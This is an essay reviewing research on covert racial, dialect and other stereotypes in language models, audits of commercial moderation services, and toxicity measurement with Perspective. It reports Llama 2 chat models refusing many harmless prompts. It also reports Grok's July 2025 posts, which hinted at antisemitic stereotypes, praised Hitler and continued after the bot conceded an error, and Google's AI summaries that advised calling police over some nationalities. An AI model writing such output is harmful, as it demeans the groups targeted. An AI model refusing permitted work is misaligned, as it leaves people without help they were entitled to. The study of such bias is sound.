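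A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed, especially with only nine prompt wordings per model. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval for the covert change is about −0.3 to +0.6. Human feedback may therefore have made covert stereotypes somewhat more favourable, but probably by less than half as much as it did overt ones.

The comparison by Hofmann and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 in GPT-3 to 0.187 in GPT-3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The gap between overt and covert bias widened because overt bias decreased. GPT-3.5 is also a later model than GPT-3, so other changes in training may have contributed to the differences.

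They attribute the gap to people knowing about overt racism and acting against it. Developers filter it out of training data and raters penalise it, but common collections of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty would also lead us to expect this gap, because two outputs with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other. If no comparison depends on dialect, the reward does not directly push the model to change how it describes the speakers.

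### Reading "black" as a colour

Hofmann and colleagues found that covert bias survived human feedback, but Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment increased it. They compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which learned from the same text and differ only in their later training. Their 9,232 prompts covered three stereotypes that link Black people with negative qualities, guilt and weapons. An explicit prompt asked how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". An implicit prompt asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with such objects or qualities. The table gives the percentage of biased answers. An unbiased model would score 0% on the explicit test, by rejecting the statements, and 50% on the implicit test, by matching at random.

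| Test | Base model | Aligned model | No bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Implicit, words marked as colours | – | 93.6% | 50% |
| Implicit, names such as DeShawn and Jake | – | 38.5% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model usually reads the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours, so whatever it learned about avoiding racial stereotypes does not take effect. The last two rows fit this explanation. When the prompt said that the words were colours, the model answered almost exactly as it had with the words alone. When names signalled race instead, its bias reversed, and it matched the negative words with the White names more often.

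They looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with a method called activation patching. They copied the model's internal representation of "black" or "white" from a word-matching prompt into a new prompt, which asked whether a blanked-out term referred to race or colour. They then measured

(change in probability of "color") − (change in probability of "race"),

which is positive if the copied representation is more about colour. In the aligned model, the result was 0.188 for the plain words, 0.189 for words marked as colours, and −0.345 for names. In the base model it was −0.022 for the plain words, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the base model keeps both meanings available.

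Two experiments on the aligned 8B model tested whether awareness of race would reduce the bias. In one, the researchers replaced the representations of "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", and biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on 431 ambiguous questions with answers that treated the words as races, which cut biased answers to about 42% and also reduced bias on explicit questions. Debiasing usually does the opposite and tries to make a model forget the sensitive concept.

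The experiments support the mechanism to different degrees. Swapping representations is the cleaner test, but it removed only a little over half of the bias, measured from the neutral 50%. The fine-tuning answers did more than mention race. One, for example, describes how employers' bias leads to different treatment of Black and White employees. Training on such text could reduce stereotyped answers by teaching the model about discrimination. The 8B model is also an odd choice for studying why models are overtly fair but covertly biased, because its aligned version gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts.

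Better instruction-following may explain the rise in measured bias more simply than the claim that alignment increased the bias itself. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and base models follow them poorly. A model that often answered at random would score near 50% on both tests, and the base model's 49.6% on the explicit test looks like such guessing. On the implicit test, a model that gave the aligned model's answers a third of the time and guessed otherwise would score 64%. Part of the rise to 91.4% may therefore reflect an existing association that alignment made easier to measure. The patching results don't settle the question, because the base model's scores barely moved even when the prompt was unambiguous (−0.038 for names and −0.022 for colours), so the method may be insensitive on a base model.

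If the aligned model takes "black" to mean a colour, matching it with "unpleasant" may reflect ordinary English, in which darkness often stands for something bad, rather than a view about race. Sun and colleagues anticipate this objection and count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. That is a reasonable standard for judging harm to readers, but it makes 91.4% a poor estimate of how the model would treat Black people. The result for names is probably a better guide to that, and it leaned slightly the other way.

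### Covert bias in models that pass overt tests

The word-matching task comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories and respond faster when the pairings fit their associations. A language model has no comparable reaction time in ordinary use, so Bai and colleagues instead gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. If Julia and Ben are the labels and the words concern weddings and offices, the score is

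(share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1.

It is 1 if the model always follows the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if the model always reverses the stereotype.

GPT-4 seemed almost unbiased on existing tests. On one that asks loaded questions without giving enough information to answer them, it correctly said 98% of the time that it couldn't tell. But in one example from a new test by Bai and colleagues, it assigned "white" to all eight positive words and "black" to all eight negative ones. Across eight aligned models, they tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health and found bias on 19. They found none for Asian or Hispanic names, and the models assigned more positive words to gay people than to straight people.

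An association with the colour black can't explain all the racial bias they found. The bias was strongest when the label was the word "black" and smaller for names of African origin, but names still affected the models' decisions. In a second test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them to two roles, neither obviously offensive. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for secretarial jobs and those with White names for executive ones.

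*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) repeated the word test with the labels "cisgender" and "transgender". Seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most cases they matched negative words with "transgender", in both English and Spanish. This study and the one by Bai and colleagues show that aligned models can be overtly fair but covertly biased. Neither study included base models, so they don't show whether alignment changed the covert bias.

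### Reasoning and stereotypes

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the length of this reasoning is something closer to a reaction time. Lai (2026), in *When AI Hesitates*, describes an experiment with M. H. J. Lee, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Implicit bias-like patterns in reasoning models*. They told reasoning models which category each word belonged in, presented the words, and counted the reasoning tokens (pieces of text) before each answer. The models used more tokens when the required pairing went against a common stereotype than when it agreed with one.

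Because the instructions determine the right answer, this method can detect a difference that the answers don't show. Lai treats the token count as a measure of effort, but differences in the count might also have other causes, such as a model recognising a well-known bias test and discussing it at length. A longer path to the same answer harms nobody directly, so the finding is better evidence of an association than of discrimination.

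Reasoning can also change a model's answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested four families of models with and without reasoning, using Bai and colleagues' word test on the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. The table gives the average scores.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
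| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, and Llama reasoned only because it was prompted to. The comparison within Claude is cleaner and shows a fall of more than two-thirds.

Reasoning had no significant effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and bad events. It also made little difference on the tests about skin tone and weight, where words like "dark" and "thin" have common meanings unrelated to people. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may bring a model's answers closer to the values it learned in alignment training. This fits Sun and colleagues' account fairly well, since a model that works through a list of words has more chance to notice that the list concerns race. Apsel and Jones warn that a lower score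 might mean less bias or just better performance on this test.

### Stereotypes across many stories

These tests have the model match words, choose between people or describe a speaker. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories instead. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation such as going to a job interview. There were 79 attribute values and 36 situations, in each of ten languages. Three language models then read every story and recorded what else it revealed about the character. The researchers kept a pairing of attributes if it was statistically significant and at least twice as common as expected:

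P(second attribute | first attribute) / P(second attribute) ≥ 2.

The study found 1,580 pairings, and 247 people in Britain rated how far each one reinforced a harmful stereotype on a five-point scale. A pairing counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Every model produced 20 to 45 harmful pairings and about 200 harmless ones. Twelve models disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance, and all 23 gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, scores 99.7% on a standard bias benchmark that uses questions instead of story requests.

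A toxicity classifier that scores one text at a time could not find most of this bias. Suppose 5% of all characters in a model's stories work in finance but 15% of the Jewish characters do, a ratio of 3. Each story about a Jewish banker may be friendly, and a correct classifier would give it the same low score as a story about a Jewish nurse. Training on that score would leave the ratio unchanged.

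The counts depend on the raters as well as on the models. Almost 90% of the raters were White and all were in Britain, and Le Jeune and colleagues expect that the raters missed some stereotypes from other cultures. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so a test in English would miss many of them. The design also doesn't show which attribute causes a pattern, so a pattern recorded under one attribute may be about another. In English, for example, the harmful associations with Christians seem to reflect stereotypes of working-class Latin American immigrants.

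Developers now often train models on preferences supplied by language models, but the study gives reason to doubt that such preferences would correct the problem. The same 23 models also rated the pairings, and their ratings correlated moderately with the human ones (0.62). However, they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about income, education, age, religion and immigration, and slightly overestimated it for gender. Education, employment and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, so a model trained on these ratings would get too little correction on education and income, where it needs a lot.

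### Do the tests predict behaviour?

The main objection to word-association tests is that a model's score may predict little about what it does for users. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three artificial tests of bias about gender and occupations with three realistic tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. The artificial tests didn't predict the results of the realistic ones. Of the seven models tested, the one that looked least biased on an artificial test did best on a realistic task no more often than chance. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result is a serious problem for ranking models by such tests.

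Psychologists have the same dispute about people. Apsel and Jones note that people's scores on the Implicit Association Test correlate only weakly with the attitudes they report, and that many researchers now think the test reflects regularities in a person's surroundings more than private prejudice. This objection matters less for language models, which learn from regularities in text, but whether those regularities affect decisions is a separate question.

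Bai and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons failed partly because the association test and the behaviour test covered different things. They matched the content of their two tests and had GPT-4 complete one after the other. Each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But they put both tasks in the same prompt so that they could pair the scores. GPT-4 could therefore see its own word list when it made the decision, and a model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written. Bai and colleagues also concede that matching the content may make the decision task less realistic. More modestly, they argue that the word test can serve as a first sign of where to look, since nobody can test every possible decision.

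GPT-4 showed less bias when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no than when it compared two people. In the yes-or-no format, for example, it approved of female students studying science in 91% of cases. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for African American English. A tool that ranks job applicants against each other may therefore discriminate more than one that scores each application separately, even if both use the same model.

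Small changes in a prompt can also change the results, so researchers have mostly averaged over many versions. Hofmann and colleagues used several prompt wordings, Sun and colleagues varied the word order, and Bai and colleagues added automatically generated variants, for a total of 33,600 prompts. Averaging makes it unlikely that a single phrasing produced the findings, but developers can't use an average to predict the effect of the particular prompt in their product. Le Jeune and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful associations, whereas a request for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

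Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian. They either showed a model a passage in dialect beside the same passage in standard German, or only stated which writer used dialect. The models were biased against dialect speakers in both cases, for example by assigning them farm work and the other writer a job in psychiatry. But stating the dialect produced more bias than showing it, which reverses the usual pattern. So naming a group doesn't always reduce a model's bias. Perhaps alignment training had reduced these models' overt bias about race and gender but not about speakers of German dialects, which would agree with Hofmann and colleagues' view that training removes the prejudices developers know about.

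### From human preferences to toxicity scores

There are two gaps between these studies and implicit toxicity. The first is that they measure a model's associations, not the prose it writes. A model that links a dialect with laziness might write a condescending reply, or the link might never show in its replies. The hiring conversations that Dammu and colleagues collected come closest to connecting associations with prose. In them, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote covertly demeaning dialogue about caste but not about race, as one would expect if its training had concentrated on prejudices familiar in the United States. But nobody measured the same model's associations about caste, so the connection remains a guess.

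The argument from Hofmann and colleagues carries over quite well to the second step, from human preferences to classifier scores. Human raters can object to anything they notice in a reply, while a toxicity classifier responds only to what it learned to count as toxic. If human feedback barely affected covert stereotypes, there is little reason to expect a classifier's narrower signal to do more, unless discouraging hostile text also happens to weaken the associations. The increase that Sun and colleagues report is a weaker guide, because training on a toxicity score alone would not reproduce it if it came partly from better instruction-following.

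A reward can also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models often disfavour texts in African American Language, another name for the dialect, and are on average about 4% less accurate on them. Toxicity classifiers have a similar fault, which Xu and colleagues traced to raters who mistook the dialect for rudeness. Training a model with either kind of score could teach it that the dialect is something to avoid, and so might strengthen a covert bias rather than leave it unchanged. Researchers could test this by giving a model Hofmann and colleagues' dialect test before and after detoxification with a classifier, but none of these studies did.

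## Audits of moderation services and cases from deployed chatbots

Websites and app developers that don't want to build a toxicity classifier can use someone else's. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run moderation services that, like Perspective, score a text for hate, insults and other categories. Outsiders can't inspect the models behind these services, but they can submit texts and look at the scores. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent these four services and Perspective more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

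The texts came from four public collections. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) are better tests of implicit hate. Wen and colleagues also used ToxiGen, and SBIC focuses on posts that imply stereotypes. The table gives error rates for ToxiGen and SBIC in per cent.

| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: false positives | SBIC: missed | SBIC: false positives |
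|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9 | 7.2 | 25.1 | 12.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 | 50.3 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 32.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.0 | 3.3 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| Perspective | 75.4 | 1.2 | 55.0 | 21.8 |

The OpenAI figures for ToxiGen in this table correct an apparent misprint. *Lost in Moderation* prints a miss rate of 33.2% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Since half of the texts are hateful, the accuracy would then be

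100 − (33.2 + 5.6)/2 = 80.6%,

but the paper gives 70.3%. An earlier audit by three of the same researchers, *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), has the same 70.3% beside a miss rate of 56.0% and a false positive rate of 33.2%. Those don't fit either. If 33.2 is a slip for 3.32, however, the accuracy and the F1 score both come out as published. OpenAI's service therefore probably missed 56% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, more than Amazon's did. The printed 33% would have been the lowest miss rate of the five.

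All five services had lower miss rates on Civil Comments, between 2% and 28%. Google's low miss rates don't show that its service can tell hateful text from harmless text, because it also flagged so much harmless text. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385.

Some of the misses come from where the threshold is set. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, doesn't depend on the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 83%, although it missed three-quarters of the hateful texts. It often scored implicitly hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but still too low to be flagged. A lower threshold would catch more of these texts but also flag more harmless ones. It would help less on SBIC, where Perspective's AUC was 74% and it already flagged more than a fifth of the harmless posts.

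The reported miss rates may also understate how often the services miss the subtlest texts. For their overall results on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the backhanded compliments that only some readers notice.

### Isolating the effect of identity terms

If a service wrongly flags more texts about gay people than about Christians, the texts about gay people may simply be harder to judge. To rule this out, the researchers changed only the identity term in a sentence and compared the two scores. "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The difference,

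score with the majority term − score with the minority term = 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06,

is negative when the minority term makes a sentence look more hateful. They did this for 34 terms, in 25,738 pairs of very short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of every service on both sets of sentences. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". An increase of 0.24 would move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past the common threshold of 0.5. Terms for Asian and Latino people had little effect, and the Latino ones often scored lower than "white". The choice of term affected the scores of OpenAI's service least. The differences were mostly smaller in hateful sentences, where the score is already high and has less room to rise.

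The researchers also used Shapley values to look for the words that contributed to real errors. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score from uncovering it, taken over every possible order of uncovering the words in a fully masked sentence. Suppose a service scores a fully masked two-word text at 0.1, "gay" alone at 0.5, "wedding" alone at 0.1, and "gay wedding" at 0.4. Uncovering "gay" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The value of "wedding" is −0.05, and the two values add up to the total change of 0.3.

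Words like "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among those that contributed most when the services flagged harmless texts. When the services passed hateful texts, the words that contributed most included "lucky", "health" and "brave". Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely on identity terms and therefore miss hate that doesn't contain them. The swapped sentences are strong evidence for the first claim. The second is plausible but has weaker support, because the researchers calculated Shapley values only for errors, and positive words could be just as common in texts that the services judged correctly. If positive words do lower the scores, toxic chatbot output is more likely to pass, since chatbots' usual style is full of them.

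### Counter-speech and reclaimed slurs

Counter-speech, the term researchers use for replies to hate speech, often quotes the hate it answers. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves. A classifier that reacts to words will tend to flag both. To see how often this explained the errors, two of the researchers sorted a sample of 928 false positives from ToxiGen and HateXplain by hand. The table gives some of the categories as percentages of each service's false positives.

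| Category | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Neutral sentence with an identity term | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Hateful after all | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

These are not error rates for counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. The error rate for counter-speech is

(counter-speech's share of false positives × overall false positive rate) / counter-speech's share of harmless texts,

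and the audit doesn't report the last quantity. Take a service that wrongly flags 40% of harmless texts, with counter-speech making up 9% of those flags. If 4% of the harmless texts are counter-speech, the service flags 90% of it. If 9% are, it flags 40%, no more than it flags of other harmless text. So the claim that these services over-moderate counter-speech may well be right, but the table can't establish it. The absence of reclaimed slurs among Perspective's false positives doesn't show that it handles them well, either, since the sample may have contained very few.

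The last row shows that benchmark labels contain mistakes too. The researchers also sorted 1,086 misses and judged that 7% to 12%, depending on the service, were not hateful. They were unsure about another 12% to 18%. Most of the remaining misses fell into groups such as implicit hate, descriptive statements and unusual names for the target.

### How far the audits apply today

The 2024 audit reported preliminary results for the same services except Perspective. It tested them on ToxiGen, HateXplain, Jigsaw's comments and MegaSpeech, a collection expanded with a language model. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI missed between 37% and 44% of the hate in MegaSpeech. Google missed only 12% but flagged 41% of the harmless texts. On ToxiGen, the figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are almost identical in both audits, so the later audit is better seen as an extension of the earlier one than as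 independent confirmation.

Neither audit used replies from current chatbots. ToxiGen and MegaSpeech contain machine-written text, but their hateful and harmless statements average about 18 words, whereas a chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs and depend on the user's question. The error rates describe how the services treated these collections in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw didn't disclose the date or version of their models, so customers can't easily tell whether a service has changed since. The researchers got consistent results when they repeated their first two experiments a few months later, but they describe the audit as a snapshot. Perspective won't be available to test again after December 2026.

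### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

Unlike audits, cases from deployed chatbots involve real text that reached the public, but they come to light because someone found the text shocking.

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X, posted a series of antisemitic replies. CBS News reports that one responded to a screenshot of a person who had supposedly celebrated the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok pointed out her surname, which is common among Jews, and added a stock phrase implying that people with such names always turn up in cases like this. The reply contained no slur and didn't mention Jews. When users asked about the remark, Grok explained the stereotype. A user then asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, and Grok named Hitler with approval. Grok had also misidentified the person in the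 screenshot. It conceded this mistake in some replies but continued to make antisemitic comments, sometimes later in the same conversation.

xAI deleted posts and announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. This fits the reply about Hitler, for which a user had set up the question, better than it fits the remark about the surname. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, suggested other causes to PolitiFact. Grok had learned partly from posts on X, and a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change its answers. The posts alone can't settle which of these mattered most.

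The news reports include no classifier scores for the posts, and no published study appears to have scored them. Scoring them would be informative because the same chatbot moved from insinuation to open praise of Hitler on one topic. xAI didn't describe its filter, but if it resembles the services in the 2025 audit, it should catch much more of the open praise than of the hints about surnames.

The posts also don't show how common such replies were. Estimating that would require a random sample of Grok's output, which *Asking Grok* (2026) shows researchers can collect. The paper searched X minute by minute for Grok's replies from March to May 2025 and assembled 169,137 of them, along with the posts that prompted them. If one reply in 10,000 contained an antisemitic insinuation, a sample of that size would include about 17. If the sample contained none, the true rate would probably be below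 2 in 100,000. Someone would still have to find the insinuations, and a classifier would probably miss many of them.

The sample ends before July, and the same method might not have worked for the July episode. The researchers had to exclude exchanges in which either post was deleted or otherwise unavailable, so a sample taken after xAI's clean-up would have lost the replies that mattered most.

### Google's AI answers in August 2026

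Google often displays an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above its search results. In August 2026, people noticed that these summaries treated some nationalities as dangerous. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit post by searching Google for statements that they were alone with someone of a particular origin. For an African or an Indian, the summary warned of possible danger and recommended leaving or calling the emergency services. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports that the summary for a Briton suggested making tea, and the one for a Haitian noted that nationality made no difference.

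French journalists then tested other chatbots. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, found that all three favoured the Western nationalities tested over several African ones, to varying degrees, and presented Roma as dangerous. The tests differed slightly because only Gemini responded to the bare statement. ChatGPT and Claude had to be asked a direct question, which may have pushed them towards making a judgement.

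Google replied on X on 20 August that the results were not what they should be and that it was working on improvements. It also said the answers varied with the exact search and were not specific to any one group. By 26 August, according to Hajdari, the same searches produced generic answers or a request for more context. But two days later, Capoccia (2026) reported in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* that some answers were still biased. Hajdari mentions no response from OpenAI or Anthropic.

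None of these reports mentions a classifier score. A low score would have been defensible, because advice to call the police if you feel in danger is harmless on its own. It becomes insulting when it is given for an Algerian but not for an Italian. As with the stories in *StereoTales*, a reader has to compare several texts to see the bias. A classifier that reads only the answer can't detect it, though one given both the search and the answer might flag that a nationality alone had prompted the warning.

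These comparisons swap identity terms as the audit did, but they compare generated answers instead of scores and are much less controlled. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, reproduced a hostile answer about Muslims and found nothing similar for Christians or Hindus, though other users reported such answers for other religions. Mitra, an information retrieval researcher, thinks the results almost certainly vary with place, time and user, and that Google may also be sampling from several possible answers.

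Chance could therefore produce some of the striking pairs. Suppose half of all answers included the police warning, whatever the nationality. One search for an Algerian and one for an Italian would then show the warning only for the Algerian in a quarter of attempts, and people mostly post the attempts that look bad. Repeated searches would solve this. If the warning appeared in 50% of answers about one nationality and 20% of those about another, about 40 independent searches for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The agreement between several outlets makes pure chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't reliably show how large the differences were.

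### Outside audits of chatbots

Organisations that campaign against hate have begun to test chatbots more systematically, for example through the AI Index of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) summarises more than 25,000 interactions with six models between August and October 2025. Human and AI evaluators assessed how well each model recognised and countered hateful or extremist ideas. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Tom's Guide reports that Grok scored lowest, with 21.

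The index tested models on survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst on summaries, where some models repeated arguments for antisemitic theories without a warning or counterargument. This looks like the gap between overt and covert bias, since a survey question makes the subject obvious, while summarising doesn't require an opinion. But a faithful summary has to report the document's arguments, so some of these failures may be disagreements about what a summary should do.

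ADL divides its results into anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist themes, not by whether the hostility was coded or open. A claim that Jews control the banks can be made openly or hinted at through surnames, and the published categories would put the two together. The index therefore can't show whether models handle insinuation worse than open hatred. ADL's earlier study, from March 2025, is less relevant to this question because its 34,400 responses came from asking models directly how far they agreed with various statements.

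The choice of themes is also open to dispute. Scholars have long disagreed about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic, and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (2026) cites work on two rival definitions, the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's and the Jerusalem Declaration's. Someone who prefers a narrower definition might reject part of ADL's anti-Zionist category, and therefore part of the overall score, but accept the results for classic stereotypes about Jews.

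*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) avoids most of this dispute by asking about Nazism. It tested six assistants, including Grok, with simulated users who were either neutral or thought that history had judged the Nazis too harshly, and who pressed for a clear answer. On a scale where 10 was the target, no answer scored below the midpoint, and Grok's answers to the sympathetic user all scored 10. These scores contrast markedly with Grok's posts of July 2025, although a private conversation differs from a public thread. The question was very direct, so the result provides no evidence about hints like the one about the surname.

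## Measuring a model's toxicity with an imperfect classifier

Developers usually measure a model's toxicity by running a classifier over many of its outputs and reporting the flag rate, which is the share of outputs flagged as toxic. The flag rate can be low because the model writes little toxic text or because the classifier misses most of the toxic text.

### Scores close to zero

For the paper *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers gave each model prompts from ToxiGen about 13 minority groups and labelled the output with a classifier trained on ToxiGen. The classifier flagged 24.60% of the output from the base model with 70 billion parameters and 0.01% from the chat version, which Meta had trained on safe example replies and human preferences. It flagged between 0.00% and 0.02% of the output from the smaller chat models.

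A similar classifier missed 75% of the implicitly toxic replies that Wen and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5-turbo. But a miss rate of 75% can't explain Meta's result, because if 4% of the output were toxic, the classifier would still flag 1% of it, not 0.01%. If 2% of the chat model's output was toxic, the classifier missed at least 99.5% of that toxic output. So either the model wrote very little toxic text in response to these prompts, or nearly all of it was a kind the classifier can't detect. The first explanation seems more likely, given how much safety training the model had, but the score can't rule out the second.

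Refusals may account for some of the improvement, because a model that declines to continue a text about a minority group gets a perfect toxicity score. Versions of the chat model refused 15% to 27% of 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "bomb" drink, and more safety data led to more refusals.

Meta also had people rate replies to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The 34-billion-parameter chat model broke the guidelines in roughly 4% of cases. These prompts also covered crime and bad professional advice, so this result doesn't conflict with the near-zero ToxiGen score, but it shows that the score didn't mean harmful replies had almost disappeared. Meta warns in its paper that such benchmarks were designed for base models and may not cover adversarial prompts. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) used prompts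 from real conversations with chatbots. The 70-billion-parameter chat model had the lowest overall toxicity score of the models tested, but that score was 17.9. It isn't a percentage of outputs, so it can't be compared directly with Meta's 0.01%.

Scores near zero also leave no meaningful differences between groups to analyse. For the base models, Meta reported that prompts about Mexicans, Latinos and women tended to produce the most toxic text. It published no such breakdown for the chat models because every figure was effectively zero.

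Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tried to measure implicit toxicity separately. They tested DExperts, one of the decoding methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison, on the smallest version of GPT-2. DExperts uses two additional models, an expert fine-tuned on harmless comments and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones. It makes the probability of each possible next token proportional to

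P(base model) × [P(expert) / P(anti-expert)]^α.

A token that is more probable under the anti-expert than under the expert becomes less likely, and α sets the strength of the effect.

With prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective scored 4.2% of GPT-2's continuations at 0.5 or higher, but none of the continuations written with DExperts. With prompts from ToxiGen, it flagged 1.5% of the DExperts continuations. The paper describes this as a fall in the safety rate from 100% to 98.5% and concludes that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate.

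The fall could be much larger or not real at all. Perspective was the only grader, and in the 2025 audit of moderation services it missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements. Surana and colleagues also didn't test GPT-2 without DExperts on the ToxiGen prompts. These prompts are more provocative, so they would be expected to produce toxic output more often even if DExperts worked equally well on both sets. Among the failures, the researchers found stereotypes presented as facts, coded language and backhanded compliments, but they examined only texts that Perspective had flagged, so they would have missed subtler ones. They acknowledge that Perspective may struggle with implicit hate, and that using several classifiers and human raters would have been better.

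### When the same classifier filters and grades

If a developer filters a model's output with a classifier and then measures the filtered output with the same classifier and threshold, the measured toxicity will be 0% whatever the classifier's recall. This result doesn't show how much toxicity remains. With the error rates in the first section's hypothetical table, 3.1% of the filtered output would still be toxic.

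In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues argue that a looser form of this circularity affected much of the research on toxicity. They reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers filtered training data with it, used its scores as labels for new datasets and detoxification methods, and then evaluated the resulting models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. Their examples include RealToxicityPrompts and DExperts. If Perspective mistakes a reclaimed slur for abuse, filtering with it removes texts that use the slur this way from the training data, and evaluating with it then gives the model a better score for not writing them.

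The problem is less serious where researchers also used another standard. Welbl and colleagues, for example, filtered data with Perspective but also had people rate the outputs, and the ratings exposed many of Perspective's false positives. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about the loop rests on the literature review and other qualitative evidence, and they did not measure how much the errors grew.

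Perspective also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained it, without version numbers or a public record of the changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the unchanged texts of RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic, so 49% fewer were labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. A developer who compared a new model's score with one published a year earlier could therefore have reported an improvement that came entirely from changes in the classifier.

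The remedy was to score both models' outputs again on the same day. Nobody will be able to do that after 31 December 2026, when Perspective closes. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another one. Some researchers used Perspective until close to the end. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), for example, used it to compare seven models.

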